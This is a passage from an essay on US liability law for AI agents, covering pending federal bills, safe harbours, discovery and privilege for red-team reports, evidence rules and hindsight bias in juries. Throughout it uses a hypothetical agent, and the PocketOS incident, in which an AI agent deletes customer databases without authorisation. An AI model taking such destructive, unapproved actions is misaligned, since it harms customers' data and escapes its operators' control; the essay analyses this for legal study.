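Several federal drafts would impose duties on developers but offer little protection in return. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes talks led by Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. The bill would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care to design against catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and override state AI laws. Negotiators had published no text by mid-September.

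The details of that override could matter more than any safe harbour. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device barred injured patients' state-law claims about its safety. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it held that federal approval of a drug's label did not bar such claims. If Congress based an AI law on the device statute, a company whose model passed federal review could become largely immune from negligence suits over it. If Congress overrode only state statutes specific to AI, ordinary negligence law would still apply.

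Another draft, from Senator Marsha Blackburn, would make both developers and deployers responsible for preventing foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The Great American AI Act, a House draft, would require large developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and undergo third-party audits, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office.

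### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, introduced in the US Senate by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, is the most developed of the federal liability bills. It would treat AI systems as products and let plaintiffs sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties or a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the bill prescribes no particular safety steps and relies on liability to encourage them.

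Its rule on compliance closely follows the ordinary law. A product that violates an applicable safety statute or regulation is automatically defective with respect to the risks that the statute or regulation addresses. A court may consider compliance, but compliance doesn't prevent it from finding a defect. On the strict liability claim, the plaintiff still has to prove a defect, but a developer can lose even if it "exercised all possible care".

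The bill defines "design" to include unexpected behaviours as well as training, testing and auditing, so a plaintiff could argue that careless red-teaming is careless design. It defines "harm" to include financial injury, which would remove the obstacle that victims of purely financial loss face in many states. However, the section on who can sue lists attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. Courts usually read "individual" to mean a human being, so the car rental firms might have to persuade an attorney general to act, even though the bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer".

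Under the bill, a deployer that merely licenses and uses an agent becomes liable as a developer only if it substantially modifies the agent or intentionally misuses it, or if the developer is insolvent or otherwise out of the court's reach. Leaving a powerful access token in a file is neither a modification nor intentional misuse. A deployer that did so could still face a negligence claim under state law, because the bill displaces state law only where the two conflict.

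The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) objects that the bill's findings assume chatbots have caused deaths, although no court had yet ruled on liability. That complaint is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the bill's liability rules are wrong, since plaintiffs would still have to prove their cases.

### Recklessness, hacking and strict liability

Hawley's bill with Senator Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, concerns only hacking. According to Roll Call, Hawley wants AI companies to be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. The bill would amend the main federal hacking statute to create criminal and civil liability, according to a Taiwanese report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Operators would be liable for knowingly running agents that recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that an agent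 could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

The standard for the developer therefore seems closer to negligence than to recklessness. A developer that publishes tests of its model's hacking ability would itself provide the proof that it knew of the danger, and the case would depend on its safeguards. Refusing to test would help the developer no more than it does in ordinary negligence law. Attaching criminal penalties to that standard is more troubling, since a jury that knows about the attack may easily believe that the developer should have known.

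Reports conflict on whether the senators have introduced the bill. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that they had. *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) reported a day later that they had announced plans to introduce it.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would give documentation the least weight. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes its aim as making it easier for third parties to sue. If the act covered lost data, the hypothetical company would pay for the $200,000 a year in expected losses that remain after it adds the approval step. The company would still have a reason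 to test, because each prevented deletion would save it money, but it would gain little by proving afterwards that it had tested carefully.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has published a model bill on catastrophic harm that explicitly makes compliance with industry practice irrelevant. At the Senate hearing, LaCasse reports, Ohm proposed a narrower rule that would impose strict liability for serious physical injuries or deaths linked to AI cyberattacks.

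Congress had enacted none of these federal proposals by early December 2026. Unfinished bills lapse when its current term ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

| Proposal | What testing and documents would do for a developer | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Publication earns a shield when professionals use the AI | Introduced in June 2025, not enacted |
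| Illinois SB 3444 | Publication earns a shield against claims over catastrophic harm | Not enacted |
| California SB 813 | Certification earns protection in injury and property claims | Not enacted |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | They help show that the developer met its duty of care | In negotiation in September, not enacted |
| AI LEAD Act | They are evidence in negligence claims but no defence to strict liability | Introduced in September 2025, not enacted |
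| AI Agent Accountability Act | They can prove knowledge of hacking ability, or reasonable safeguards | Announced in September 2026, not enacted |
| CLAIM Act | Reasonable care is no defence | Draft released in October 2026 |

### Fixed rules and their loopholes

Companies want safe harbours partly because, under an open standard, jurors already know what went wrong when they decide what the company should have done. A fixed rule reduces that problem. If a statute requires 10,000 tests and a block on unapproved deletions, the jury only has to decide whether the company had run the tests and installed the block by launch day, and the accident doesn't change the answer. The company also knows what the statute requires before it spends money on compliance.

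Companies can satisfy a rule without achieving its purpose. Suppose a safe harbour protects any agent that makes no more than two unauthorised deletions in 10,000 tests. An agent with a true rate of 5 per 10,000 would cause about 50 deletions a year if it performed 100,000 tasks, but it would have about a 12% chance of passing. If the company could take the test five times and submit its best result, that chance would rise to about 49%. The rule works only if companies must report every attempt and somebody checks that the test tasks resemble real ones.

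Rules that reward publication are even easier to satisfy. Anthropic, for example, published its February 2026 risk report while its bioweapon classifiers were off for contractors' chats. It would have received full credit under a statute that required only a published safety report, but not under one that required the safeguards to be running.

Fixed rules also go out of date. NIST wrote its Generative AI Profile in 2024, before many businesses had given agents access to live systems, and it is not mainly about what an agent should be allowed to delete. Texas partly avoids this problem by referring to the profile's most recent version. Without such updating, a safe harbour can excuse an industry for falling behind the available technology, which Hand refused to do in 1932.

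A rebuttable presumption seems a better compromise than immunity. A statute could presume that the invented company had taken reasonable care if it reported all its tests and the database itself blocked every unapproved deletion. The customer could rebut this by showing that the company learned of a new danger after launch and did nothing. The presumption would give jurors a fixed starting point, but the company would still have a reason to monitor the agent in use.

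Legislators could also reserve fixed rules for precautions that almost everyone accepts, such as access tokens with narrow permissions and confirmation before permanent deletion, and leave disputed ones like the second review to juries. Mistakes under the two approaches hurt different people. A safe harbour that is too lax leaves strangers uncompensated for their lost data, while juries that are too harsh make the company pay first. The company can often insure against that cost or pass it on to the customers who benefit from the agent.

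## How safety documents become evidence, and why some are never written

A customer who lost $1 million because of the invented company's agent can't prove much without the company's files. Suppose the customer has just sued, and the company's red team had written a report before launch describing the two deletions.

### Preserving and requesting the report

A company can generally delete documents on its normal schedule until it reasonably anticipates a lawsuit, which may be well before anyone files one. It must then suspend that schedule and preserve relevant documents, and it must act quickly if its logging system erases an agent's records every 30 days. After Jer Crane wrote publicly that PocketOS had contacted lawyers, Cursor's maker and Railway could hardly say they expected no claim. PocketOS also had to preserve documents, because its own customers might sue it.

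If a company carelessly loses electronic records that can't be replaced, a federal judge can order measures to make up for the damage to the other side's case. But the judge can tell jurors to assume that the records were unfavourable to the company, or enter judgment against it, only after finding that the company meant to deprive the other side of them. Judges can also order a company to keep records it would otherwise delete. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to do this with ChatGPT conversations, because news publishers suing it for copyright infringement wanted to examine them.

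In discovery, the customer's lawyer would ask for every test in which the agent deleted data. US federal rules allow requests for any unprivileged material that is relevant and proportional to the needs of the case. European courts can order less disclosure under the new product liability directive. The company might persuade a judge that handing over the transcripts of all 10,000 test tasks would be excessive, but that argument wouldn't work for the two that went wrong. The judge can also issue a protective order limiting who may read the material, so the report wouldn't necessarily become public.

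### Privilege and work product

*Attorney-client privilege* protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. It can extend to a technical expert whom the lawyer hires to help give that advice. It does not protect the underlying facts, so an engineer who watched the agent delete a database must say so if asked under oath, even after telling the company's lawyer. *Work-product protection* covers documents that a party or its representatives prepare in anticipation of litigation. An opponent can sometimes get the factual parts by showing a substantial need for them.

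A red-team report from before launch will rarely qualify for attorney-client privilege or work-product protection. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) explain in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* why courts usually order companies to hand over similar security tests. Before an accident there is normally no lawsuit to anticipate, and companies run the tests to improve their systems, not to get legal advice. Premera Blue Cross, a health insurer that suffered a data breach in 2015, tried to withhold technology audits from the two previous years. The court called them "normal business functions performed on a regular basis" and held that putting lawyers in charge of them made no difference.

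There are exceptions. The restaurant chain Arby's successfully withheld communications that its lawyer and a technical consultant had exchanged before a breach, because the consultant's only job was to help the lawyer judge whether Arby's met the payment card industry's security standard. The invented company could probably withhold a lawyer's memo on the legal risks of the two deletions, but not the test results.

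Privilege also conflicts with outside review. A company can lose attorney-client privilege by showing a document to a third party, so a developer that managed to make its red-team report privileged would risk losing that protection by giving the report to a reviewer like METR.

### The Capital One report

Companies have a stronger claim to keep documents secret after an accident, when they expect to be sued, but Capital One, an American bank, made that claim and lost.

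Capital One had signed a contract with the cybersecurity firm Mandiant in 2015 so that it could respond quickly to a breach. A work order from January 2019 covered incident response, forensic analysis and a final report. In July 2019 the bank confirmed a breach and hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. Four days later, Mandiant agreed to do the same kinds of work on the same payment terms, but under Debevoise's direction. Mandiant sent its report to Debevoise in September. According to the law firm Willkie (2020), the report also went to about fifty Capital One employees, four regulators and an accounting firm. The bank paid part of the bill from its cybersecurity budget and later relabelled the payments as legal expenses.

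When customers sued, a magistrate judge ordered the bank to hand over the report, and a district judge upheld the order in June 2020. The ruling, *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*, applied a two-part test. The bank could withhold the report only if litigation was a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote it and Mandiant would not have written essentially the same report anyway. Nobody disputed that litigation was likely. But the old and new contracts described the same services, and the bank's main evidence of a difference was that lawyers had directed the work and received the report first. The bank argued that a report for business purposes would have concentrated on fixing the problem, but the judge found too little evidence for this.

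An AI developer would be in the same position if, after an accident, it asked its usual red team to repeat the usual tests and addressed the report to outside lawyers. It would do better to run separate investigations for its engineers and its lawyers. The retailer Target protected its lawyers' investigation of a data breach this way in 2015. The engineers' findings would still be open to discovery.

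Claiming work-product protection can also create a problem with preservation. A developer that says it anticipated litigation on 1 July will find it hard to explain why it was still deleting logs on 15 July.

### How lawyers changed the reports

Schwarcz and colleagues studied how companies and their lawyers respond to these rules. Between 2020 and 2022 they conducted 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with cyberattacks. At least two researchers attended each interview, and one took notes because early participants had been uncomfortable with recording. The researchers then sent a summary of their findings to all interviewees for correction. A companion paper, *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), added an online workshop to check the findings.

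None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report after a breach, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in under 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". One lawyer said the share of cases with a written report had fallen from about 75% to 25% or less since the Capital One ruling.

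When investigators did write a report, lawyers edited it. One lawyer's guidelines were "no adjectives, no adverbs". Several lawyers especially wanted to keep out recommendations. If an investigator recommends nine improvements, the client makes three, and one of the other six would have prevented the next breach, the list is very useful to a plaintiff.

Most of the investigators thought this secrecy damaged security. Technical staff had no document to show managers when asking for money, and lawyers who passed on advice by word of mouth sometimes got it wrong. Lawyers were also more willing to allow a report when the company had been well protected, so the worst failures were the least likely to be written up. Many of the lawyers replied that spoken recommendations were good enough.

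Tests done before a breach are closer to red-teaming, and the findings about them are less alarming. Most participants doubted that companies were skipping these tests for fear of lawsuits, because the tests were too useful to skip. But several lawyers said they tried to prevent risk assessments that made a client look bad. One received an assessment covered in red warnings and told the security firm to leave it as a draft. The lawyers justified this by saying that security firms exaggerate dangers to sell more work, which is plausible. Still, softening an assessment makes it harder for a manager to tell an exaggerated danger from a real one.

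Interviews like these can show how a practice works but not how common it is across an industry. The researchers also did not interview companies' in-house general counsel, who might have described more cases in which written reports survived. Nobody appears to have done a similar study of AI developers, but they have much the same reasons to edit their documents, and a cautious lawyer would favor a risk report that gives the risk only as "low".

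### What jurors may hear about later fixes

The judge still has to decide which documents jurors can see. The two deletions are plainly relevant, and a judge would exclude them only if they were likely to mislead or inflame jurors far more than inform them. The rule against *hearsay* keeps out most out-of-court statements offered as proof of what they assert, but it is little help to the company, because its opponent can use its employees' statements about their work against it. It is somewhat harder for the company to use the same report to prove that its agent was safe, because it has to find an exception to the rule or call the testers as witnesses.

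Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, a plaintiff can't use measures taken after an accident that would have made the harm less likely to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The main reason, according to the textbook chapter *§ 13.02 Rationale* from Carolina Academic Press, is to avoid discouraging people from making things safer. The other reason is that a repair is weak evidence of earlier fault. Baron Bramwell, an English judge, made this point in 1869 when he said that the world getting wiser as it gets older does not mean "it was foolish before".

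Suppose the hypothetical company adds its approval step a week after the $1 million loss. The customer can't use that change as evidence that the company was at fault. But the rule allows such evidence for other purposes, including contradicting a witness. The customer can also use it to prove that the company controlled the system or that the precaution was feasible, if the company disputes those points. If the company's engineer testifies that an approval step was technically impossible, the customer can tell jurors that the company built one within a week. A sensible defendant would admit that the step was possible and argue about its cost.

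The rule protects companies less than they might hope. It limits what jurors hear but doesn't limit what the other side can obtain in discovery. According to another textbook chapter, vLex's *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined*, the rule generally doesn't cover reviews and studies carried out after an accident. If the company reran its 10,000 tests and found nine deletions, it would need work-product protection to keep that result from the jury. Most federal courts also apply the rule only to the defendant's own fixes. If the car rental firms sued only Cursor's maker, jurors could probably hear that Railway had changed its API within days, and Cursor's maker might want to present that evidence itself.

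### An agent that changes every week

Rule 407 makes most sense for a machine that stays the same until someone gets hurt and the owner adds a guard, but an agent may change every week. The hypothetical agent makes about 20 unauthorised deletions a year, or one every two and a half weeks, so nearly every update comes after a deletion that affects one customer and before one that affects another.

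The rule covers only changes made after the harm in the lawsuit. The official notes to its 1997 amendment (Justia, *2010 US Code*, 2010) confirm that it doesn't cover earlier changes, even those made after the company designed or sold the product. This matters when developers release updates gradually. Suppose the approval step reaches a tenth of customers on Monday, and on Wednesday the agent deletes the data of a customer still waiting for it, causing a $1 million loss. Jurors can hear about the update because it came before the loss. The company would have to explain that releasing updates in stages is itself a precaution, which is true but may not convince the customer.

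Courts disagree about whether to exclude evidence of later safety changes that are unrelated to the plaintiff's accident. *Limiting Limited Liability* (McQuillan, 2023) compares two cases. In *Chlopek v. Federal Insurance* (2007), a woman lost most of a toe after using a cooling device continuously, and the manufacturer later added a warning against doing so. The appeals court excluded the new warning and held that the manufacturer's reason for adding it was irrelevant. In *In re Davol* (2021), about hernia implants, a trial judge required a connection between the injury and the later measure before excluding it, because otherwise the exclusion rule would have "no logical limit".

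Suppose the company switches to a newer model to make its agent faster, and deletions happen to fall by half. Jurors might hear about the switch as proof of fault under *Davol*, but not under *Chlopek*. McQuillan prefers to require a connection, while the Drug and Device Law Blog thinks the rule's simple wording does not allow that requirement. The blog has the better reading of the text. For agents, *Chlopek* also has a practical advantage, since a developer that makes 52 updates a year would otherwise have to argue about its motive for each one. Neither approach stops a plaintiff from using test results the company had before the accident.

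### What the Los Angeles jury saw

A trial over social media shows how much internal documents can matter to a jury. A 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley, sued Meta and Google's YouTube, alleging that the design of Instagram and YouTube had made her use them compulsively as a child and damaged her mental health. In March 2026 the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%.

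Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) describes some of the documents the jurors saw. One Meta document read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." An internal memo reported that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. When Kaley's lawyer questioned Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about such documents, he replied that people would not keep using a product that gave them a bad experience.

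Both documents came from ordinary work on attracting and keeping users, not from safety testing, and a company would hardly think of sending such work to its lawyers for protection. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* reports that Kaley also presented internal documents in which executives discussed their products' addictive effects on children. An AI developer should therefore expect plaintiffs to ask for sales plans and launch schedules as well as red-team reports.

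The documents were evidence of what the companies knew, but they couldn't prove that Instagram had harmed Kaley in particular. On that question, the defence pointed to abuse at home and to her therapist's records, which never mentioned social media as a cause. Jurors also heard from Kaley, therapists and engineers, so nobody can say how much the documents contributed to the verdict.

They probably mattered more for punishment. Fortune (2026) reported that the jurors found malice, so they would hear new evidence before setting punitive damages. In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from Kaley's side, quotes the judge as finding substantial evidence of "a willful and conscious disregard" for young users' rights and safety at Instagram. Meta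 appealed in July, and YouTube said it would too, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

In August Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to end a separate trial and settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The settlement gives some idea of the sums at stake when a company considers another trial, though it decided nothing about the documents.

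### Who knew what, and when

Punitive damages depend heavily on who at the company knew about the danger. In California, a plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than for compensation. To win punitive damages from a corporation for an employee's conduct, the plaintiff must also link the wrongdoing to an officer, a director or a *managing agent*, meaning someone with substantial discretion over company policy.

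The damages could therefore depend heavily on who signed the invented company's launch form. If a product manager with no say over company policy approved the launch, and no executive knew about the deletions, the customer might win compensation but no punitive damages. If the chief technology officer had read the engineer's memo about the $300,000 approval step and written "cut for launch" on it, the company would face a much greater risk of punitive damages. A record of the same officer delaying the launch for two weeks to add the step would be excellent evidence for the defence.

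Computer records can also undermine a sign-off. If the officer signed a form confirming that they had reviewed the 90-page test report, but the company's document system recorded the file as open for two minutes, the signature would hurt the company more than help it.

Action logs record what the agent did after launch. A good log includes each command, its time, the credential the agent used and whether a person approved the action. Courts generally don't treat automatic machine entries as hearsay, though someone must show that the logging system works properly. Logs can also show when a company learned of a problem. If the invented company's monitoring system reported three deletions to managers in May and the $1 million loss came in June, the company can't base its defense only on what it knew at launch.

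Rules for self-driving cars are more specific about what to record. The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a recorder that stores information about a car's sensors for the 30 seconds before a collision. A 30-second record would have covered the whole nine-second PocketOS deletion, but not the moment when somebody left a powerful token in a file. Agents need logs that go back much further and record changes to their permissions.

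Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest using an agent's observable behaviour as evidence of human fault. A court would treat the agent's pursuit of a goal as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. Using safety features this way is sensible because people chose them. Inferring intent is riskier because an agent may pursue a goal that nobody at the company wanted, and a log of its actions can't show whether anyone did.

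### Should the law protect candid safety research?

Some companies have asked courts for a *self-critical analysis privilege*, which would protect honest internal reviews even if no lawyer was involved. The idea goes back to *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a federal court let a hospital withhold the minutes of staff meetings about patient care. The court thought doctors would not criticise one another frankly if patients' lawyers could read what they said.

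Most courts have since refused to recognise the privilege or kept it very narrow. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about confidential tenure reviews. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to protect routine safety reviews done before an accident. It said companies have plenty of reasons to carry them out even without the privilege, including avoiding lawsuits. Judges are also reluctant to create privileges because each one keeps relevant evidence out of court. Legislators can create them, as Congress did in 2005 for certain patient-safety reports.

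Lawyers who favour confidentiality argue that people need to be able to discuss problems frankly. An article on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' commentary, says the aim is to protect discussions that opponents can easily take out of context, "not to hide adverse facts". The interviews by Schwarcz and colleagues partly support this argument, since they describe lawyers removing the warnings and recommendations that engineers need.

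On the other side, the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, welcomed the release of internal documents in the social media trials because it exposed a gap between the companies' safety claims and their own evidence. The case for access is particularly strong for AI agents, because a victim can't rerun a pre-launch test once the developer has replaced the model. The company's report may then be the only evidence of how that version behaved.

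Schwarcz and colleagues propose making investigations after a cyberattack confidential, whether or not a lawyer runs them, and requiring companies to disclose specific forensic evidence in return. According to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022), companies could not waive the protection, and it would not cover security measures from before the incident. Limiting the protection to investigations after the incident seems right, because companies apparently test before an accident even without a privilege, whereas many avoid writing anything down afterwards.

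The line would be harder to draw for an agent that changes every week, because a test done after one customer's deletion also comes before the next customer's. If the privilege covered everything written after an incident, the invented company, with 20 deletions a year, could almost always claim it. Legislators could avoid this by protecting only engineers' opinions and recommendations about a particular accident, and leaving test results, logs and sign-offs open to discovery. An engineer could then write "we should have required approval" without giving the customer's lawyer an admission to use in court, but the company would still have to disclose the two deletions.

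## How knowing the outcome changes judgments of care

Jurors who read the invented company's test report will know that the agent later deleted a customer's database, which the company's managers could not have known at launch. Rule 407 can exclude evidence of some later repairs, but no rule of evidence can exclude the accident itself, because the trial is about it. Knowing about the accident can distort the jurors' verdict in two ways.

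*Hindsight bias* is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was beforehand. A juror with this bias looks at 2 deletions in 10,000 tests and thinks the company must have seen the disaster coming. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even if the outcome was no more predictable. A juror with this bias accepts that the risk looked small at launch but still thinks less of the manager who took it. An expert witness who explains the failure rate may correct a juror's hindsight bias, but probably won't do much to reduce outcome bias.

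### The Gurkha experiment

Psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper reprinted in 2003, contains the first experiments on hindsight bias. He gave students in Israel a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four endings had been. One group read no ending. Four other groups each read a different ending, presented as the true one. Students who read no ending gave the British a 34% chance of victory on average, while students who read that the British won put it at 57%.

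Fischhoff found the same pattern with a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychiatric cases. In all 24 comparisons, people thought an ending was more likely if they believed it had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds, and the increase was largest for unlikely endings. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students who knew an ending to answer as they would have without knowing it, which is close to what a judge asks of a jury. The students still overestimated what they would have known.

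The ending also changed which facts students considered important. The account mentioned that British officers learned caution only after serious setbacks. Students who thought the British had won found this highly relevant, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won found it much less relevant.

Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, so a typical person who knew the ending gave it a higher probability than about 73% of those who didn't. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists this as a success and two later attempts as failures. In one of the failures, Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant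 difference, with a pooled estimate of only 0.12. Rubin quotes a 2026 paper by Blank and colleagues, who concluded after a failed experiment of their own that the generality of the bias "has been overestimated".

Guilbault and colleagues' 2004 meta-analysis of 95 studies found an average hindsight effect of 0.39 standard deviations. In an earlier review, the law professor Jeffrey Rachlinski estimated that hindsight raises the perceived probability of an event by about 15%, according to Peters's *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* (1999). Lawyers can therefore expect a moderate effect on average, and sometimes none.

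### A drawbridge and a railway

Some experiments on legal decisions have found larger effects. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, gave 76 Stanford undergraduates a problem much like the invented company's. A city has built a drawbridge and could pay an operator $100,000 each winter to watch it. Without an operator, ice or debris might catch under the bridge and cause a flood costing $1 million. The operator is worth the money if the chance of a preventable flood in a given year is above 10%.

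Some students heard the evidence at a planning meeting before anything had happened, and others heard it at a trial after a barge had lodged under the bridge and the river had flooded a bakery. The witnesses gave nearly the same testimony at both. A meteorologist, for example, said that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years but had never risen as high as the new bridge. At the meeting, 6 of 25 students (24%) wanted the city to hire a bridge operator. At the trial, 15 of 26 (57.7%) held the city liable for not hiring one.

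The groups were small. When the students at the trial are combined with a third group, who heard the same trial with a warning about hindsight, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 54 percentage points. The mock jurors also weren't told about the plaintiff's burden of proof, and a trial encourages people to assign blame, which a planning meeting does not. Kamin and Rachlinski concede that the planners, rather than the jurors, may have misjudged the probability, because people may underestimate disasters that haven't happened yet. Even so, the city had to decide as the planners did, without knowing the outcome.

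In *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*, Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999) showed people eligible for jury service a video about a railway that had been ordered to stop using a hazardous section of track. A third decided, before any accident, whether the railway should have to obey the order. The others learned that a train had derailed and polluted a river, and decided whether the railway should pay punitive damages.

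Hastie and Viscusi, in *What Juries Can't Do Well* (1998), give the figures for these 277 people. Before the accident, 33% decided against the railway, compared with 67% afterwards. The average estimate of the chance of a serious accident was 34% before and 59% after. It made no difference whether the accident had cost $240,000 or $24 million.

Lempert (1999), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, obtained the materials from Hastie and found that the two groups had received different facts. People deciding beforehand learned that most derailments do little damage and that many trains carried just one tank car of detergent among a hundred or so mostly empty cars. People deciding afterwards were not told this, but learned that spilled detergent had devastated a trout hatchery and that the railway had already lost on negligence. The two groups might therefore have given different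 answers even without hindsight bias.

Lempert also separated the participants who had acted as jurors from those who had given a personal opinion. Among the mock jurors, decisions against the railway rose from 37% to 59%, compared with the published rise from 33% to 67%. Exxon had helped pay for the research while appealing a punitive award of about $5 billion over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Lempert vouches for Hastie's integrity, but argues that no single study could justify taking punitive damages away from juries. The mismatched facts are reason enough not to treat the published rise as a measure of hindsight bias.

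Neither experiment let participants discuss the case before deciding, as a real jury would. Lempert thinks discussion might reduce the bias, particularly if the judge encouraged jurors to talk about it. But hindsight bias seems to come partly from trying to explain why something happened, because people then give most weight to the facts that point towards it. Discussion could therefore strengthen the bias if jurors work out together why an agent deleted a database, for example. In the many cases that settle, a lawyer may well have valued the claim without discussing it with anyone.

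### Blame and punishment

In *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, Kneer and Skoczen varied the outcome of a story while keeping the earlier facts the same. They ran ten experiments with 2,043 people and published their plans in advance. In one story, a strawberry farmer houses her workers near a river and spends the money for temporary flood barriers on refurbishing their kitchens. The river stays low in one version and floods in the other, killing a worker and two children. People who read about the deaths thought a flood had been more likely, and rated the farmer as more negligent by about 0.6 standard deviations. They also thought she deserved more punishment, by 1.18 standard deviations.

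Another group compared both versions side by side. About 80% rated the two farmers equally negligent, but only about half thought they deserved equal punishment. Most people therefore seem to think luck shouldn't affect a finding of negligence, even though it affects their findings when they see only one ending. Many think it can properly affect punishment. If jurors feel the same way, a company's bad luck may influence punitive damages more than the finding of liability.

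To isolate outcome bias, researchers have to tell people the risk in advance. In a 1988 experiment that Peters describes, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey told participants that 8% of patients die from a certain heart operation, then asked them to rate a surgeon's decision to go ahead with it. Participants rated the decision more favourably if the patient had survived. Only 20 people took part, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* and also found that the outcome affected the ratings.

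The severity of the harm may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. In another study that Peters describes, anaesthetists reviewed 21 cases in which patients were injured. Their ratings of the care as appropriate fell by 31% when they thought the injuries were permanent rather than temporary. The railway experiment found no effect of severity. It is therefore unclear whether a company would look more careless if its agent had deleted a whole customer database rather than an old log file.

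### How a loss changes the arithmetic

Suppose the invented company has added the approval step but not the second review, which would cost $250,000 a year and prevent only half of the remaining $200,000 in expected annual losses. Then a customer loses $1 million in the first year and sues. If knowing about the loss makes jurors think such losses were three times as likely as they were, they will put the expected loss at $600,000 a year. The second review would then seem to prevent $300,000 in losses a year for $250,000, so leaving it out would look negligent even though it was reasonable.

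Tripling is a strong assumption. The second review looks worthwhile only if jurors multiply the risk by more than 2.5. In Fischhoff's experiments, knowing an outcome multiplied the odds people gave it by between 1.2 and 3.5, with an average of about two. For rare events, doubling the odds is almost the same as doubling the probability, so with an average effect the second review would still not look worthwhile. But Fischhoff found the largest effects for unlikely outcomes, and a lasting loss is very unlikely in any one task.

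Jurors who overestimate a risk because they know the outcome can wrongly find a company negligent only if the precaution it skipped costs somewhat more than it would save. A company that left out the approval step would be negligent even if jurors estimated the risk accurately. If the second review cost $1 million a year, jurors would have to overestimate the risk by a factor of more than ten before the review seemed worthwhile.

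The customer's lawyer can credibly use the company's own tests to argue for the higher figure. Three times the measured rate is 6 deletions per 10,000 tasks, which is inside the confidence interval of 0.24 to 7.2, so the lawyer can say the company never ruled it out. The company can reply that its best estimate was 2 and that the true rate could equally have been lower. Its reply would be stronger if it had run 100,000 tests and seen 20 deletions, because the interval would then be about 1.2 to 3.1, which excludes 6.

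### What an accident can teach

Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, argues that jurors may be right to use an accident as evidence of what the defendant knew, though not of what they themselves would have thought beforehand. This requires that the defendant was in a position to know about the danger and may not have revealed everything.

Sanchirico illustrates the point with two urns, each containing 100 balls. One has 75 red balls and 25 black, and the other has 25 red and 75 black. Somebody picks an urn by tossing a coin. An insider draws a ball from it, looks at it in private and puts it back. An outsider should think there is a 50% chance that the ball was red. Then someone draws another ball from the same urn in public, and it is red. There is now a 75% chance that this is the mostly red urn, so the chance that the insider saw a red ball is

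0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

In this analogy, the red balls stand for danger and the public draw stands for the accident. The accident gives an outsider good reason to think it more likely that the insider had a warning. In the drawbridge experiment, the mock jurors might reasonably have suspected that the city, which had operated the bridge for months, knew more about the danger than the evidence showed.

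This argument is much stronger against a company whose lawyers kept the engineers' findings out of writing than against one that hands over a complete test report. Jurors can read in the report what the company knew, but without a written record, the accident may be some of the best evidence they have of it.

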